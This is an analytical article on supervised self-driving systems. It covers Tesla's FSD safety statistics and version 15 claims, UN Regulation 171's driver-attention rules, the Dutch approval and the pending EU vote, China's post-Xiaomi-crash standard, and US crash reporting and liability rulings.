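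Tesla counts a collision against FSD if the system was active in the five seconds before impact. This rule is sensible because it includes crashes where the driver took over just before impact. It can also count a crash that the driver caused against FSD, as in Katy. In its letter, NHTSA uses 15 seconds, which would include more crashes that followed a handover.

Above all, the figure of 6 million miles between major collisions is for a car with a driver watching it. The figure would be the same if the car alone would have a major collision every 600,000 miles and the driver prevented nine out of ten, or if it would have one every 60,000 miles and the driver prevented 99 out of 100. The figures are some evidence that FSD and its drivers do reasonably well together, but they cannot show what would happen if the drivers stopped watching.

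### Version 15 and the "25x" claim

Estimating how the car would perform alone requires knowing how often the driver prevents a crash. Tesla comes closer to reporting this for version 15, saying that the new vision encoder, the part of the network that processes camera images, improved "the critical intervention rate by 25x". Tesla trained the encoder on millions of internet videos and also uses it in its robotaxis and humanoid robot.

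But Tesla does not define a critical intervention or give the rate before and after. A 25-fold improvement could mean going from one critical intervention every 2,000 miles to one every 50,000, or from one every 20,000 miles to one every 500,000, and the difference matters to anyone who might stop supervising. Tesla also does not say whether the figure comes from customers' cars, its own test drivers or simulation.

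Phil Duan, who works on self-driving at Tesla, wrote on X that version 15 is "25x safer than v14 across the fleet". This is a stronger claim, because an intervention is not a collision. If version 15 had 25 times fewer major collisions than the cars in Tesla's October report, it would have one about every 150 million miles, and Tesla could claim to be more than 200 times safer than the average driver. In its launch video, Tesla still claims to be nine times safer. The release notes also list better detection of road signs, small animals, debris and chains, and better avoidance of deep standing water, but they include no measurements.

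If the improvement is real, it makes staying alert harder for the driver. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would make six critical interventions a year at a rate of one every 2,000 miles, but only about one every four years at a rate of one every 50,000. By the time he needs to intervene, he may well have stopped expecting to, so the car's check on his attention would matter more.

Tesla has made the cabin camera's attention check less strict for some drivers. According to the release notes, version 15 improves driver monitoring in two ways. It makes the check work more often when the driver wears a hat or sunglasses, which should help because the camera can then check drivers it could not check before. It also changes the check by "decreasing strictness in higher speed driver profiles", which drive faster. At 80 mph a car travels 36 metres in each second that the driver looks away,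 compared with 29 metres at 65 mph.

Tesla gives no reason for the second change beyond listing it as an improvement. It may want to spare attentive drivers needless alerts, which were common in the IIHS study. In one of the posts that NHTSA asked about, Musk had also said an earlier update would "substantially reduce the need for driver attention". Yet The Straits Times reported that Tesla still maintains that FSD requires a "fully attentive" driver. If it does, fewer errors by the car don't justify letting the driver look away for longer, and Tesla would need evidence that drivers under the looser check still intervene in time.

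## Rules that keep the driver responsible

Tesla could loosen version 15's attention check without asking a regulator, because the United States has no federal standard for driver monitoring. In the EU, an authority must approve a driver-assistance system before the maker can sell it, and a UN regulation sets time limits for warning an inattentive driver. China tightened its rules after a fatal crash in March 2025. The driver remains responsible for watching the road in all three places, but the rules differ in how much the car must do to keep the driver attentive.

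### What Regulation 171 counts as watching

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, has set minimum requirements for Level 2 systems since it took effect on 22 September 2024. Its introduction describes overreliance as a likely result of good engineering, because drivers trust a better system more and supervise it less. According to the same introduction, monitoring can detect physical signs that a driver has disengaged, but not whether he is mentally engaged.

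The car must monitor the driver's hands and eyes. The hands count as disengaged when they are off the wheel, and the eyes when the driver's gaze or head turns away from the areas that matter for driving at that moment. The maker defines these areas but may not include the dashboard. If the driver keeps looking away while the car is moving faster than 10 km/h, the car must respond in stages.

| Time since the driver looked away, at most | What the car must do | Distance covered at 70 mph |
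|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Tell him to look at the road | 156 m |
| 8 seconds | Repeat this more strongly, with sound or vibration | 250 m |
| 13 seconds | Tell him to take over at once | 407 m |
| 18 seconds | Begin to bring the car to a stop | 563 m |

The limits for taking hands off the wheel are looser. A driver who lets go but watches the road may go ten seconds without a warning. A stronger warning must follow within another ten seconds, and the car must begin to stop within ten seconds after that.

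Looking at the road for only 0.2 seconds can end the count. Ford's BlueCruise had the same two limits, so they would not have produced a warning just before the San Antonio crash. The regulation requires makers to deal with repeated short looks away, for example by demanding a longer look at the road afterwards. But unlike Euro NCAP, it lets the maker and the approval authority set the numbers.

When the driver ignores every warning, the car must come to a safe stop. On a highway, a system that can propose or start lane changes must also be able to move the car to a slower lane or the emergency lane, where that is possible and safe. This reduces the danger of stopping in a fast lane, which worried Christopher Hart of the NTSB after the Williston crash. After a second forced stop, the system must stay off until the driver restarts the car.

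### What the regulation asks of the system

The requirements for perception are less strict. The regulation uses "shall" for what a system must always do and "shall aim to" for what it may sometimes fail to do. Avoiding a collision is a "shall aim to" requirement, and it applies only once the system detects the risk, so it does little about a trailer that the car never detects. Authorities test cars on tracks and public roads, which should expose the worst gaps. But the drafters accept that a system might not obey every country's traffic rules, and they expect the driver's involvement to compensate.

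Makers must also list the conditions their system is not designed for and identify those the car cannot detect. For each condition the car cannot detect, the maker has to convince the authority that the car remains safe. NHTSA asked a similar question about Tesla's cameras in fog and glare, but only after nine crashes. The rule's weakness is that makers can list only the limits they know about.

Some of the rules would have mattered in the Ford crashes. Emergency braking must work before the system can start, which is close to what the NTSB asked of Ford in 2026. When the car detects a lower speed limit, it must reduce its set speed to match, though the maker may let the driver reject the change. In the Philadelphia work zone, a car that had detected the signs would have slowed from 72 mph to 45 mph unless its driver rejected the change.

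### Hands-free driving and manoeuvres the car starts

The original regulation covered manoeuvres that the driver commands or confirms, but left blank the rules for those the system starts by itself. A first set of amendments added them. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), an entry in a database of vehicle rules, these amendments also let a system skip asking the driver to put their hands on the wheel. The amendments became binding on 26 September 2025, according to a United Nations notice (2025).

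A second set of rules lets the system start manoeuvres on roads other than highways too. The countries that apply the UN rules adopted it in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group in Brussels, explains that the new rules allow a car to overtake without the driver's confirmation. The driver may have his hands off the wheel on motorways but must keep them on it elsewhere.

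Some governments wanted evidence before going further. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) reproduces the record of a January 2026 meeting where China's representative asked whether anyone had shown that the earlier version was safe enough, and Norway's representative raised a similar question. The chair of the drafting group answered that each set of amendments added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. That answer explains the purpose of the amendments but gives no evidence that the earlier version was safe enough. Norway also objected that hands-free driving and system-started manoeuvres may bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

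A May 2026 proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would allow hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads, which have at least two lanes, a barrier between directions and no level junctions or crossings. The car would have to prompt the driver to put their hands back on the wheel at least seven seconds before such a road ends, which is 253 metres at 130 km/h. The working party sent this proposal for a vote in November 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*.

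ETSC argues that people supervise badly once the car does most of the driving, and that asking them to intervene "in a split second" invites disaster. Experiments by Victor and colleagues and by the IIHS support the first point, but they also show that drivers can keep a hand on the wheel without supervising well, so a hands-on rule protects less than it appears to. Dropping the rule would still add risk, because drivers would need time to reach the wheel, and because checking their attention would depend entirely on a camera of the kind that apparently mistook looking at a phone for looking at the road.

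### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for highways and city streets. In its statement, RDW stressed that a car with the system is not self-driving and that the driver must always remain in control.

Regulation 171 covered only part of what Tesla wanted to sell. For the rest, RDW used Article 39 of the EU's approval rules. Article 39 lets a member state make an exception for technology that has no common rules yet, according to heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands*. The approval was valid only in the Netherlands, but other countries could recognise it.

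Before the approval, testing covered 1.6 million kilometres on EU roads, over 4,500 track scenarios and more than 13,000 rides with customers, according to Electrek (2026). That much testing can reveal common errors, but it is very little for measuring how often serious crashes happen. By Tesla's North American figures, manually driven Teslas have a major collision about every 2 million miles, which works out to an average of half a collision over 1.6 million kilometres (1 million miles). A system as safe as a human driver and one twice as dangerous could both easily drive that distance without a major collision.

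Alvarez (2026), in *Dutch RDW goes fully transparent on its Tesla FSD Supervised approval process*, reports that RDW's data experts reran Tesla's statistical analysis themselves. They compared test cars running the system with recent Teslas that lacked it, which is a fair baseline. But if Tesla's staff supervised many of the test drives, the results are weaker evidence about owners, who have no employer checking on them.

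RDW published an account of its procedure in June, after the Dutch parliament questioned the minister responsible, but according to Popa it kept the safety review secret at Tesla's request. ETSC sent RDW a list of questions that the review might answer, including how reliably the car detects a driver who is holding something and how far RDW had relied on amendments that were not yet law.

RDW also said in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with the system "without any relevant incidents", according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*. At Tesla's North American rates, that distance would produce about seven major collisions with manual driving and two or three with FSD, though both numbers should be lower in the Netherlands because Dutch roads are safer. The result is encouraging if "relevant" covers every major collision, regardless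 of fault, but it shows little about how well drivers supervise if the word covers only crashes that RDW blames on the software.

American experience with Tesla's supervised self-driving system is also not a reliable guide to its use in Europe. TimesLIVE's *Tesla gets Dutch approval for supervised self-driving cars* (2026) reports that the Dutch regulator RDW considers the European and American versions not comparable. In Europe, an authority checks each update before drivers get it. Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at Thatcham Research, acknowledged these differences to WardsAuto but warned that long periods of smooth driving create a false sense of security on both continents.

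### The new name and the vote in Brussels

Germany's transport ministry called the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading because the system does not take over all of the driving. During talks in September 2026, Tesla offered to change the name to "Tesla Assisted Driving", and RDW approved the change for the display, the manual and other information for drivers.

Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, found that little besides the name had changed. Tesla's German page was a translation of the American one, still claimed that the system was seven times safer than human drivers, and ended with a section headed "The future is autonomous". Regulation 171 forbids makers to mislead customers about a system's capabilities, so the dispute may continue despite the new name.

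Tesla also agreed with Germany to reduce how far drivers can set the car to exceed the detected speed limit, from up to 50 percent in the version approved in April to 10 percent. A comfortable stop on a dry road takes 27 metres from 50 km/h, 31 metres from 55 km/h and 51 metres from 75 km/h, according to the formula that Vassilev and colleagues use. The old setting could therefore nearly double the stopping distance in a town, and so the distance at which the driver had to notice an error.

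Regulation 171 lets the driver choose a maximum speed but forbids the system from defaulting to one above the speed limit. Sweden's transport administration wants Tesla to remove its system's ability to speed before the EU approves it. Bhattacharjee reports in *Tesla Faces Crucial Dec. 15 EU Vote on Self-Driving Tech* that ETSC asked regulators in September to reject the system over the same feature.

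A committee of national experts may decide on the Dutch request on 15 December 2026. The draft agenda lists it "with possible vote", after meetings in June and October ended without one. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 percent of the EU's population. Twelve European countries already allowed the system by early December, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Assisted Driving gets partial approval in China, but it’s still hands-on* (2026). The largest is Italy, which joined in November.

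Germany will vote in favour. TechCentral.ie reported that France would not authorise the system as it stood, but Teslarati later reported that the French transport minister has said he will support it. With France, Germany and Italy in favour, the population threshold would be much easier to reach.

Reports also differ on what would happen after a rejection. TimesLIVE wrote in April that individual countries could still allow the system. According to the Danish road authority, which TechCentral.ie cites, the Dutch approval would lapse after six months and the national approvals based on it would end too. The Danish account is more specific and probably right, so hesitant governments have a reason to seek changes rather than vote no.

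RDW's best argument is that the system improves road safety when drivers use it correctly, but the dispute is about how many drivers will supervise it properly. Lower speeds help every driver who reacts late, but they are not evidence of how often drivers look away. Publishing that figure for the 40,000 Dutch cars would do more to settle the dispute than changing the name again.

### China after the Xiaomi crash

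On the night of 29 March 2025, a driver was supervising a Xiaomi SU7 as its driver-assistance system drove it along an expressway in Anhui province at 116 km/h. Roadworks had closed its side of the road. According to the timeline Xiaomi released three days later, the car detected an obstacle, warned the driver and began to slow. About a second later she took over, steering and braking, but the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h, killing her and her two passengers.

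The impact came two to four seconds after the warning. From 116 km/h, a driver who reacts in one second and then brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, needs about 97 metres to stop. The car covers only 64 metres in two seconds, so if the warning came two seconds before impact, nobody could have stopped in time by reacting to it. Watching the road would have given the driver longer, because she could have seen the roadworks before the car warned her. The car had alerted her to take hold of the wheel about eight minutes earlier.

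This version of the SU7 had no lidar. Xiaomi said its emergency braking responded to vehicles, pedestrians and two-wheelers, but not to obstacles such as traffic cones and water-filled barriers. Regulation 171 requires that a driver have time to react and control the situation when a system reaches its limits. A warning two seconds before a barrier would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

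In April 2025 China's industry ministry summoned carmakers and told them not to exaggerate what their systems could do. According to press reports of the meeting, carmakers could no longer advertise "autonomous" or "smart" driving, and the ministry would restrict the use of software updates to test new functions on customers. "Combined driver assistance" became the standard term.

That September the ministry published a draft of a mandatory national standard, proposed to take effect for new models on 1 January 2027. The draft called for monitoring of the driver's hands and eyes, and for tests on tracks and public roads. Xinhua reported in 2026 that China had issued the standard, so makers that had treated driver monitoring as optional now have to include it to sell their cars.

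Tesla received partial approval for its driver-assistance system in China in early December 2026, according to Teslarati, the only source for the terms. Drivers there must keep their hands on the wheel, unlike in the US and Europe. This means they don't have to reach for the wheel in an emergency, but it may not keep their eyes on the road.

### The United States: reports, recalls and courts

In the United States, carmakers need no approval to release driver-assistance software. NHTSA relies instead on crash reports after release. Its 2021 order requires makers to report serious crashes if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. If the reports suggest a defect, NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall, as it did with Autopilot in 2023.

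ETSC would like Europe to have a similar arrangement. Europe has no central agency that collects and investigates such reports, a situation ETSC calls "driving blind". The American reports are somewhat less complete than this comparison suggests, because they contain redactions and gaps. Even so, Europe would benefit from similar crash reporting. The second set of UN amendments partly provides it by requiring makers to report safety-critical events to the authority that approved the car. The US would also benefit from checking systems before release, as Europe does.

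State regulators have handled disputes over product names. In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In December 2025 the department adopted a judge's finding against the company but suspended the penalty, a 30-day ban on sales, to give Tesla time to comply. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing in California, and in February 2026 the department announced it would not impose the ban. Tesla has since sued to overturn the finding, and it still sells "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the US.

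Courts decide who pays for a crash. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, because he was pressing the accelerator and had overridden the car's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on a road it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was about 43 million dollars, and the jury added 200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said after the trial that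 it would appeal. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

The verdict does not bind other juries, and the case is an odd one to generalize from because the driver pressed the accelerator. But it shows that a carmaker can be held liable even when the driver admits negligence.

### Whether a warning is enough

The makers argue that the driver knows he must keep watching. They tell him so in the manual and again on the screen, and he agrees before switching the system on. He can also see the road and brake at any moment, which the company cannot do for him. If the law excused him whenever the software failed, he would have less reason to pay attention. In a case like the one in Katy, where the driver floored the accelerator, it would make little sense to blame the maker for a failure to supervise.

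Critics reply that agreeing to watch the road does not make a person able to do so for hours. Explicit instructions did not prevent every crash in experiments by Victor and colleagues. The FIA, a motoring federation, also warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* against underestimating what supervision demands of people. A manufacturer that knows this can expect some customers to stop watching, just as a power-tool manufacturer can expect some users' hands to slip.

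The makers' case is also weaker when their own messages conflict. On 3 December 2026, Elon Musk told shareholders that Tesla was very close to letting owners "fall asleep, and wake up at your destination". He was talking about the future, but the cars his customers drive today require their full attention.

On balance, the critics have the better argument about design, but the makers are right that the driver should keep a duty to watch. The Miami jury's division of fault suggests that these positions are compatible. Warnings also cannot extend a driver's consent to bystanders. McGee had accepted Tesla's terms, but Benavides, who was standing at the roadside, had not.
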